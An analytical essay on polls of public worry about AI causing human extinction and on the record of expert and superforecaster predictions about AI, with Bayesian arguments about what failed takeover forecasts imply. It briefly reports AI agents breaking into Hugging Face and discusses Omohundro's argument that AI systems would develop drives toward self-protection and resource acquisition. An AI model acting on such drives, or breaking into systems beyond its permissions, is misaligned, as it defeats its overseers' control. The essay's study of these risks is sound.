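People can worry about things they don't expect to happen. In April 2023 YouGov asked about both worry and expectation. Forty-four percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, almost the same as the share who were concerned about it, and 10 percent thought it impossible. The two answers differed more for other threats. Sixty-two percent thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end the human race, but only 42 percent were concerned about it. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion,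 which suggests that people can call themselves "somewhat concerned" when they are hardly worried.

Fewer people name AI when they have to choose among threats. In August 2025, YouGov's *Survey* (2025) asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Only 16 percent picked robots or AI, compared with 55 percent for nuclear war. Climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid also ranked higher than AI. Two months earlier, 43 percent had been concerned about AI ending the human race, so most of those concerned probably didn't see it as one of the main threats.

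The 2023 YouGov poll first asked how concerned people were about the human race coming to an end, without naming a cause, and 43 percent were concerned. The same people then saw a list of causes, and 66 percent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. Anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also fear the end of humanity, but a named cause is easier to picture. In surveys of AI researchers, respondents likewise gave a higher probability when the question mentioned losing control of AI.

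YouGov did rule out another possible influence on the answers, the order of its questions. In an earlier poll that month, the question on extinction came after one about pausing AI development, which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". The later poll asked about extinction first, and 46 percent were concerned in both polls.

People who say AI is likely to cause human extinction may not act as if they believe it. In May and June 2026 The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 voters. Twenty-seven percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent ranked AI among their top two issues. Some of those who called extinction likely may have thought it was far off, or that politicians couldn't prevent it. Others had probably never thought about it before the poll.

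### Jobs and human oversight

Most people do, however, expect AI to take jobs. In YouGov's poll of April 2026, 64 percent thought AI would reduce the number of American jobs and 7 percent thought it would increase it. Only 36 percent of workers were concerned about their own job, hours or pay. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70 percent expected fewer job opportunities. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026). The worry has grown fastest among young people, as McClain and Park (2026) also describe in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

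Pew also asks, more generally, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 37 percent were more concerned than excited in 2021, 38 percent in 2022, and 52 percent in both 2023 and June 2026. Nearly all of the increase came in the year that chatbots became famous. The increase doesn't show that more people fear a takeover, since a person might be concerned about deepfakes or homework.

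One item in the April 2026 poll comes closer to Butler's slow kind of takeover. Eighty percent of respondents were concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", and 57 percent were very concerned, compared with 18 percent who were very concerned about extinction. Asking only about extinction may miss much of what people fear about losing control. But the item also covers losses of oversight that people can reverse whenever they like, such as when a bank's managers let software turn down loans.

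### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI and human survival in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and while Coxon's warning was in the news. Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) misleadingly reported that about two-thirds warned of "moderate risk". The three groups total 63 percent, and more than half of those people chose a stronger answer.

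At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is 28 points above YouGov's April figure of 45 percent, but the two polls aren't directly comparable. It is much easier to agree that something could potentially threaten survival than that it will end the human race. YouGov also let people say they weren't sure, and 18 percent did, while only about 2 percent gave Quinnipiac no answer. Excluding the unsure would raise YouGov's figure to about 54 percent. The news probably did make people more worried, but these polls don't show by how much.

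Polls suggest that many people fear AI acting on its own to harm humans, but that more fear people misusing it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mid-September, when most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm humans, but more worried about misuse by other humans.

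### Was the public more worried than the experts?

Quinnipiac's 73 percent is a share of people, while the median of 10 percent in the latest large survey of AI researchers is a probability, so comparing them doesn't show whether the public is more worried than researchers. If every researcher put the risk at 10 percent, all of them might still call themselves very concerned.

A fairer comparison is between the share of the public who were worried and the share of researchers who put the chance of extinction or something as bad at 10 percent or more.

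| Public | Worried or concerned | Nearest survey of researchers | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January 2023 | 55% | 2022 | 48% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | 46% | 2023 | 38 to 51%, depending on wording |
| YouGov, March 2025 | 37% | December 2024 | 51% |

On this measure the two groups look much alike in 2023, and by the winter of 2024–25 the researchers look more worried. But if only researchers who gave at least 25 percent count as worried, their share in December 2024 falls to 26 percent, well below the public's. The researchers' questions also covered severe and permanent disempowerment or other very bad outcomes, while the public's were about extinction or a threat to human existence. Someone who expected machines to take control but leave humans alive and well could reasonably have given a high probability in the researchers' survey and told YouGov they weren't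 concerned. The polls covered only Americans, unlike the surveys of researchers.

The public may be less sure than researchers that AI is harmless. In 2022 a quarter of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, while in April 2023 only 10 percent of Americans told YouGov that it was impossible for AI to end the human race. However, some of those researchers may have rounded down from 1 percent, and calling an outcome impossible is a stronger claim than estimating its chance at zero.

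At the other extreme, near-certainty of doom seems to be more common among the public than among researchers. In Politico's poll, 17 percent of respondents put the risk at 90 percent or more. If the same share of researchers had done so, they alone would have contributed at least 15.3 points to the researchers' average. About another third of researchers gave at least 10 percent, which would have added 3.4 points and brought the average to at least 18.7, but the actual average in December 2024 was 18.3. So the share of researchers who put the risk that high was almost certainly below 17 percent. However, they answered 21 months before Politico's respondents, and nobody has published a comparable survey of researchers since the events of that summer.

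## Do experts forecast AI well, and are they too sure?

Experts have mostly forecast AI badly and have usually been too sure of themselves, but their errors have gone in both directions. Several founders of the field expected human-level machines decades too early. The experts and superforecasters who made predictions in 2022 expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Researchers have scored or compared hundreds of these forecasts, but their work doesn't show who is good at forecasting a takeover, and the best-known comparison contains a serious mistake.

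### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected from publications since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level machines. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. If someone predicted only a superintelligence, he used that date unadjusted.

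This makes the predictions easy to compare, but it throws away what forecasters said about their uncertainty. A prediction of "between 2020 and 2100" is recorded as 2060, the same as a prediction from someone certain of 2060. The database therefore can't show directly whether forecasters were too sure.

Experts disagreed with each other, often by fifty years. If one expert says 2030 and another says 2080, at least one of them will be wrong by 25 years or more. The most popular prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 (34 percent) fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 (39 percent) that they attributed to non-experts. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing to the prediction of dates.

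A date about twenty years away is convenient for a forecaster because it's close enough to make the work seem important but too far off for anyone to prove the forecast wrong during the forecaster's present career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

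Forecasts of "twenty years" made in 1960, 1980 and 2000 can't all be right, but this pattern doesn't prove that the latest forecasters are wrong. Someone who said "16 to 25 years" in 2012 was predicting 2028 to 2037, and that forecast is still open. The similarity to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed. A 1990 forecast that human-level machines would arrive in 2050 could not have counted as a failure by then, however bad it was.

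Armstrong and Sotala had a better argument that didn't depend on the database. Psychologists who study expertise have found that experts do well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain learns the result the next day and can do this hundreds of times a year, but someone who forecasts when human-level machines will arrive may never learn the result.

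They also distinguished "grind" from "insight". Grind is hard work of a familiar kind, such as making computer chips faster, and people can often estimate how long it will take. Insight means having a new idea, and nobody can say when a mathematician will have the one that proves the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since the 19th century. Forecasts like Moravec's, which start from the computing power of the brain, treat human-level AI as grind. That is reasonable only if the forecaster can show that no new ideas are needed, and many don't try.

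### The misread column

The claim that experts and non-experts make the same predictions rests on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data did not record whether each person was an expert. It recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, using one of eight labels, including "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken "expert authority" to mean that the person was an expert. Exactly 62 predictions had that label, which matches the number of expert predictions in their paper. Both agreed that there had been an error.

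"Expert authority" seems to have meant that a prediction relied on an expert's intuition, whether the forecaster's own or someone else's. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted AI researchers could count as an expert. Brad Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert, while Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, counted as a non-expert. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks each counted as both, for different predictions in the database.

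Grace thought the labels had some meaning. She saw only about ten obviously doubtful entries, and the people who appeared on both sides accounted for a little over a tenth of the data. But these problems were enough to make the result poor evidence about experts. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who had made them. "AGI researchers" here are people who work specifically on building human-level machines.

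| Group | Predicted 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted 75 years ahead or more |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups no longer look alike, as AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away. They may know something the others don't, but people who think human-level machines are close are also more likely to choose a career building them. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and with 95 predictions split four ways, two or three people could change a group's share noticeably.

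The correction removes the evidence that experts are no better than anyone else, but it doesn't show that they are better. Nobody can show that without knowing when human-level machines will arrive. Three of the four groups still predicted an arrival 10 to 25 years away more often than in other periods of the same length, so the preference for dates around twenty years away remains, though it is weaker.

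### Five famous predictions

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh repeated the mistaken claim about experts in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), two years before the correction. The mistake doesn't affect the five case studies that make up most of the paper.

The earliest of these forecasts is the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop. McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's 701 computer, thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They were about the best-qualified people in the world to judge, and their plan was careful, but it was far too optimistic. The 701 had about nine kilobytes of memory, so they were in effect assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for intelligence.

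Dreyfus was an outsider, but his 1965 account of the field's difficulties was much more accurate than the computer scientists' views. Anyone who judged by qualifications would have believed the wrong side. Armstrong and colleagues think the computer scientists of 1965 should have been less certain and watched to see whether the pattern Dreyfus described continued. They don't conclude that people should trust outsiders, since most outsiders' predictions about AI are wrong too.

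In his 1980 "Chinese room" thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows written rules so well that his replies look like those of a fluent speaker. Searle argued that the man still doesn't understand Chinese, so a program that did the same thing wouldn't understand it either. This argument puts no limit on what machines can do. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless draw predictions from the intuitions behind it, including one they count as correct, that the hand-written symbolic programs of the time would fail. Their reading is ingenious, but it credits Searle with a forecast he didn't make.

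Researchers split the forecasts about 2009 in Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments of these statements, counting a forecast as correct if it had come true by 2011. They chose true or weakly true in 42 percent of the assessments and false or weakly false in 46 percent, and couldn't classify the rest. Kurzweil counted 102 of 108 forecasts as correct in one review of his own (94 percent) and 127 of 147 in another (86 percent).

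Armstrong and colleagues thought 42 percent was impressive because many of the statements were specific. That seems fair, although it's hard to know how many an ordinary well-informed person would have got right. His marks also depended on the grader. In a less rigorous test, a separate group of online volunteers judged 57 percent false or weakly false.

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in 2008 that very different AI systems would develop the same "drives" to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources. His example was a machine whose only goal was to play good chess. This was an early version of instrumental convergence, so it bears directly on takeover. Armstrong and colleagues think Omohundro gave strong evidence that such drives could emerge, but needed further assumptions to show that they very likely would. They point out that many people have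 goals but no interest in power or self-improvement. A machine with much simpler goals than a person's might be more ruthless, but the assumption that its goals would be that simple also needs defending.

The paper concludes that all of these forecasters were overconfident. They rarely expressed doubt, though I. J. Good did write "for what it is worth". But overconfidence is hard to measure when people don't give probabilities. If Kurzweil had given each of his statements a 42 percent chance, he would have been well calibrated overall. The gap between the marks he gave his own predictions and the marks volunteers gave them is better evidence of overconfidence, though it concerns how well he thought he had done rather than how sure he had been beforehand. The five cases are also famous, and cautious forecasts are less likely to become famous.

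### How often did researchers cry wolf?

Muehlhauser went back to the original sources and found that the common claim that AI researchers have promised human-level machines every decade since the 1950s is an exaggeration. He puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed the possibility that human-level machines might arrive within a few decades, partly because they remembered how badly earlier forecasts had turned out.

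AI boomed again in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser thinks the boom was mostly about "expert systems", programs that copy a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. One of these, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation put together customers' computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Some magazine articles hinted at something grander, but senior researchers were already warning that the excitement would end badly. In 1984 Drew McDermott opened a panel discussion by talking about how to prevent an "AI winter". A search for published forecasts of human-level machines found only three from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz.

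The field's failed optimistic forecasts of human-level machines therefore came mostly from a few people in one period. New groups of researchers did not go on to make the same promise every ten years.

The later forecasts come from a narrow group too. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from the collection into categories. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 were by a close-knit group of futurists who had met through mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from the writer Alexander Kruel's interviews in 2011 and 2012. These three groups make up about 70 percent of the total. (Muehlhauser lists the remainder as 29, but it would have to be 19 to match his total.) The people who assembled the collection also had ties to the futurists, and might have found quite different forecasts if they had known other people.

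This weakens any conclusion drawn from how often forecasters chose dates about twenty years away. If 18 people read the same mailing lists and settle on similar dates, their forecasts aren't 18 independent judgements, and they give little evidence of what most AI researchers thought.

### Foxes, hedgehogs and futurists

Experts in other fields can be overconfident too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did worse than simple rules that extended existing trends. Tetlock divided them into "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who drew on many. The hedgehogs forecast less accurately than the foxes but tended to be more confident.

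Many professional futurists are hedgehogs, people who rely on one big idea, and that idea is usually rapid growth. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler argued that change was accelerating, citing the rise in the speed of travel from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 18,000 for astronauts in orbit. Airliners today fly no faster than they did in 1970. In *Futurewise* (1998), Patrick Dixon noted that phone lines were getting cheaper and expected homes to have many of them by 2005. Lines did get cheaper, but households had little use for so many.

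People with detailed knowledge of a subject can do much better. In his 1995 memo *The Internet Tidal Wave*, Bill Gates correctly told Microsoft's executives that the internet would transform their business. But in 2007 Steve Ballmer, his successor as head of the company, said the iPhone had no chance of gaining significant market share. Ballmer had at least as much inside information as Gates, so knowledge isn't enough to make someone a good forecaster.

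A forecaster can also easily gain an undeserved reputation for foresight. Someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 20 right has been wrong 96 percent of the time, but can still publicize the 20 successes. The only protection against this is to write down all the forecasts beforehand and score every one.

Tetlock did this in a series of tournaments for American intelligence agencies, and found that some people, the first superforecasters, were consistently much more accurate than the rest. Most of the questions had deadlines within about a year, so their record shows that they are good at forecasting the near future, but not that they can forecast the end of the century.

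### The tournament of 2022

Tetlock and others designed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to find out whether people who forecast the short term accurately hold particular views about the long term. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were superforecasters and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for persuading one another.

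The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For a disaster in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, the median expert gave 12 percent and the median superforecaster about 2 percent. These figures, like those from the surveys of AI researchers, are not probabilities of takeover.

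Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that in four months of discussion neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments. This is surprising, because two people who share all their evidence and respect each other's judgement ought to end up closer together. Perhaps the two sides didn't respect each other's judgement on this subject. The experts could say that the superforecasters knew too little about AI, and the superforecasters could answer that people who choose to study a danger tend to fear it already.

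The Forecasting Research Institute later tried again with a smaller group. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for the questions whose answers, due by 2030, would do most to change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best of these to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one, so they didn't expect to resolve much of their disagreement this decade.

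### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Several of the questions were about AI. For the four about AI benchmarks, the table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

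| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3 percent gives a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The experts' forecast of 8.6 percent gives 0.84, which is only slightly better.

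If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But they weren't independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, which raised the results on all four, so it's fairer to say the forecasters made one large mistake than four.

The experts' better results on AI don't show that they were better forecasters. Experts in both AI and green technology expected faster progress in their own field than superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI, which advanced quickly, but less accurate on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against a median forecast of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01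 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that these rules suited many of the questions, which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy because individual errors partly cancelled out, but even the median didn't beat the rule that trends continue.

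### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel called LEAP, which asks AI scientists, people in industry, economists and superforecasters for predictions about AI every month. Repeating questions shows when people change their minds, and the panel will produce many more forecasts with known results than the 2022 tournament did.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. They also found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between experts.

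Someone who relies on a single expert can be too sure, even if that expert reports their uncertainty honestly. Suppose one expert expects an event in 2035 and another expects it in 2045, each with a standard deviation of five years. Each forecast has a variance of 5² = 25. The two dates are each five years from their average of 2040, so the disagreement adds another 25. Someone who trusts both experts equally should have a total variance of 50, or a standard deviation of about seven years instead of five.

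The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the panel's experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger impact than they had about nine months earlier. The median forecast was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, an AI would have to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that such an AI arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who had been the more pessimistic group about AI progress in 2022.

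Forecasters may still be underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports the panel's low median forecasts for AI benchmarks and notes that forecasters had underestimated such scores before. But the panelists disagreed widely. On a hard programming test, a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60 percent by 2030. The accuracy of forecasts on questions like this should eventually show which panelists deserve more attention.

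Even a careful survey can be misreported. One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked people to predict what share of the panel would later choose each description. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented these predicted shares as the probabilities of the three scenarios, which can be very different. If everyone is certain that 30 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" and 70 percent "moderate", the predicted share for "rapid" is 30 percent, but everyone thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will choose it. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the error.

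Although some other recent groups were too pessimistic, people who answered a separate survey about 2025 got the benchmarks about right, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. They were forecasting only one year ahead, which is much easier than forecasting three, and by then everyone had seen how quickly the test scores were rising.

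### Too early in 1960, too late in 2022

Forecasters were too optimistic in 1960 and too pessimistic in 2022 partly because they were answering different questions. Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do all human work. The tournament's participants predicted scores on particular tests over about three years. AI can pass an exam much sooner than people expect while human-level machines take much longer than expected, because an exam doesn't test most of what people do.

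The technology was different too. In 1960 researchers had programs that could prove simple theorems and play draughts. They needed new ideas to reach human intelligence, and nobody could know how many, but some assumed that building more of the same would be enough. By 2022 researchers had a method that kept improving as companies gave it more data and computing power. Over the next three years, progress on the tests was closer to Armstrong and Sotala's grind, so extending the trend worked better than it had for Simon.

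Past experience probably played a part too. After 1973 researchers had learned that bold predictions were embarrassing, and superforecasters had done well in earlier tournaments by assuming that dramatic changes rarely happen. That assumption works well for most questions but badly when something is changing fast, and a person who has often been right by betting against change may be slow to notice.

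But both groups were too sure of their forecasts. Someone who in 1960 gave a 90 percent chance to human-level machines by 1980 would have a Brier score of 0.81, not far from the 0.95 that the superforecasters got on the Olympiad. Because the first forecast was much too high and the second much too low, moving every forecast twenty years later would have helped in 1960 but done harm in 2022. Giving more probability to surprising outcomes would have helped both times.

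### From benchmarks to takeover

The experts' better forecasts of AI benchmark results give some support to their higher estimates of extinction, because a forecaster who underestimates how fast AI improves may also underestimate how soon it could become dangerous. But benchmark results are mainly evidence about whether powerful machines will exist, and a takeover also requires those machines to act against human control and succeed.

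Suppose that the superforecasters' 0.38 percent came from a 50 percent chance that very powerful AI would exist by 2100 and a 0.76 percent chance that it would then cause extinction. If the benchmark results persuaded them that such AI was certain to exist, their estimate would only double, to 0.76 percent, which is still about a quarter of the experts' 3 percent. Most of the remaining disagreement would be about what powerful machines would do, which mathematics test scores can't settle.

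The tournament's results support the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. This was a weak test that could easily have missed a real relationship, because there were only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, and the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. For now, though, short-term accuracy gives little reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk.

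A better test will be hard to design, because forecasters can practise on hundreds of benchmarks but not on takeovers. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks because results come slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent. If he does, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83, and if he doesn't, both will score close to zero. Neither outcome would settle whether such a machine would try to take control.

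## What can failed forecasts tell us about the next one?

Failed forecasts of a machine takeover are a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain of a date, but they give us little reason to think that a takeover will never happen. How much the lack of a takeover so far counts against a forecast depends on the date it gave. Anyone who was sure that machines would rule by 2000 was wrong, but a person who expected it in the 22nd century has little reason to change their mind yet.

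### The argument from past failures

The simplest version of the argument is that people have predicted a machine takeover since 1863 and it hasn't come, so new predictions deserve little credence. People who make this argument often add a longer list of false alarms. In *the doomers were right*, the blogger algon33 gives the list as its defenders would: Socrates argued that books would harm people's memories, and others have warned that coffee shops would destroy the social order and that machines would put textile workers out of work. Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to the fears about coffee.

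The list is odd because machines did put many textile workers out of work. In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that even the coffee warning was partly right. Kings and queens feared coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution, and people who met in them did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. His main objection is that anyone can write the opposite list, of dangers people worried about too little, such as tobacco and lead in petrol, which both did enormous harm. Examples picked to suit an argument are almost worthless as evidence, and Alexander admits that his own side picks them too when it retells the story of Rutherford and atomic energy.

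A better version of the argument relies on the pattern across forecasts rather than on picked examples. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), the number of expected technological apocalypses and the similar ways the ideas spread suggest a common pattern unrelated to how plausible each one is. People might predict a robot revolt because it makes a good story, or because it makes their own field sound important. If they would do so whether or not the machines were dangerous, their predictions are weak evidence of danger. Suppose that prominent people are 95 percent likely to warn of a takeover if the danger is real and 90 percent likely to do so if it isn't. Their warnings should then raise a 10 percent estimate that the danger is real to only 10.5 percent.

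This is a good reason to give no weight to the mere fact that famous people are worried. But it doesn't make a takeover any less likely than it would be if nobody had warned of one, and anyone who wants to know how likely that is still has to look at the machines. Palladium accepts this and says that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately.

There are also fewer failed forecasts of takeover than the argument implies. Most of the famous early forecasters of machine rule never set a date for it. In the scorecard of dated forecasts, only two about takeover have expired, and both said that it "could" happen. The forecasts that repeatedly failed were that human-level machines were close.

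Some people who worry about AI reject the use of history altogether. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) say that sceptics' use of the past to predict AI's future is on "shaky ground". Yet they also argue that nobody should call anything impossible now, because much of what AI does today would have seemed impossible a generation ago. That argument also relies on past failures, and by the same reasoning, old warnings that turned out wrong are a reason to doubt new ones.

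### How much the quiet years count

Bayes's rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim. It multiplies the odds on the claim by the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, then divides by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose that in 1970 Dora and Erik each thought there was a 50 percent chance that machines would someday take over. Dora had no idea when it might happen, so she spread her probability evenly over the 200 years from 1970 to 2170. Erik thought that if it happened at all, there was an 80 percent chance it would happen before 2000, no chance between 2000 and 2026, and a 20 percent chance it would happen later.

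| | Dora | Erik |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of takeover, as seen in 1970 | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of no takeover by 2026, if one is coming | 144 ÷ 200 = 72% | 20% |
| Chance of no takeover by 2026, if none is coming | 100% | 100% |
| Probability of takeover, as seen in 2026 | 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.50) = 42% | 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.50) = 17% |

They lived through the same 56 quiet years, but Erik has to change his mind far more because he had committed to early dates. The quiet years would lower someone's estimate from 50 percent to 1 percent only if they had placed about 99 percent of their original probability on dates before 2026.

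Dora now thinks a takeover is less likely overall than she did in 1970, but she gives next year a slightly higher chance than she gave any single year then. In 1970 she gave each year a 0.25 percent chance of being the year of the takeover. Now she has 42 percent to spread over 144 years, or 0.29 percent a year. Similarly, a long wait at a bus stop makes it more likely that the bus isn't running, but also more likely that it will come in the next minute, if it was never very likely to be cancelled.

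The example is unrealistic in one important way, because Dora and Erik never ask whether they were good at forecasting. Erik was badly wrong about the years before 2000, so he should wonder whether the rest of his forecast is worth much.

One could instead ignore everyone's theories and take a pure outside view, judging a forecast only by how similar cases turned out. A rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace does this. It assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of a takeover, and that every possible value of that chance was equally likely before looking at the record. After *n* years without a takeover, the probability of one in the next *m* years is then *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1). Counting from Butler's letter of 1863, 163 years ago, gives a 44 ÷ 208, or 21 percent, chance of a takeover by 2070. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 gives 38 percent, and counting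 from the invention of writing about 5,000 years ago gives less than 1 percent.

None of these figures is very reliable. The steam engines of 1863 couldn't have taken over anything, so the yearly chance has not stayed the same. An estimate from the outside view depends almost entirely on which cases people count as similar, though those who appeal to it often talk as if it gave a single low number.

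### Why ten failures aren't ten trials

Suppose ten people had each predicted a takeover by 2000, and each would have had an even chance of being right if they understood the subject. If their forecasts were independent, the chance of all ten failing through bad luck would be only 1 in 1,024. Ten failures would therefore be strong evidence that they didn't understand the subject.

But all ten forecasts depended on somebody building a human-level machine by 2000. Nobody did, so they all failed. If that was the only thing in doubt, the chance of all ten failing was one in two, the same as the chance of any one failing. Because the forecasts shared this assumption, the ten failures aren't ten separate pieces of evidence about the forecasters' judgement.

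Real forecasts fall somewhere between these extremes. A group of *n* equally correlated observations is worth *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them. With a correlation of 0.8, ten forecasts are worth 1.2 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.3 they are worth 2.7. Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of takeover, but it is probably high. Turing cited Butler, Michie's guests at Villa Serbelloni read Good, and many later futurists belonged to the same mailing lists. Forecasts of the same event for different years also overlap, because if machines hadn't taken over by 2000, they hadn't done so by 1980 or 1990 either.

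Present warnings have the same weakness. If fifty researchers expect a takeover because they all believe AI systems will soon automate AI research, they are making something like one forecast, and they will all be wrong if AI research proves hard to automate.

Failed forecasts count heavily against any new forecast that shares their assumptions. Moravec, for example, assumed that enough computing power would more or less bring ability with it, and the household robots he predicted didn't arrive by 2010. His failure counts much less against a forecast based on measured progress on real tasks, though that forecast may contain a new mistake.

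### Would anyone be left to record a success?

If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Any list of past forecasts that people can read will therefore contain only extinction forecasts that haven't come true, whether the danger was large or small. Because of this selection effect, the record is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

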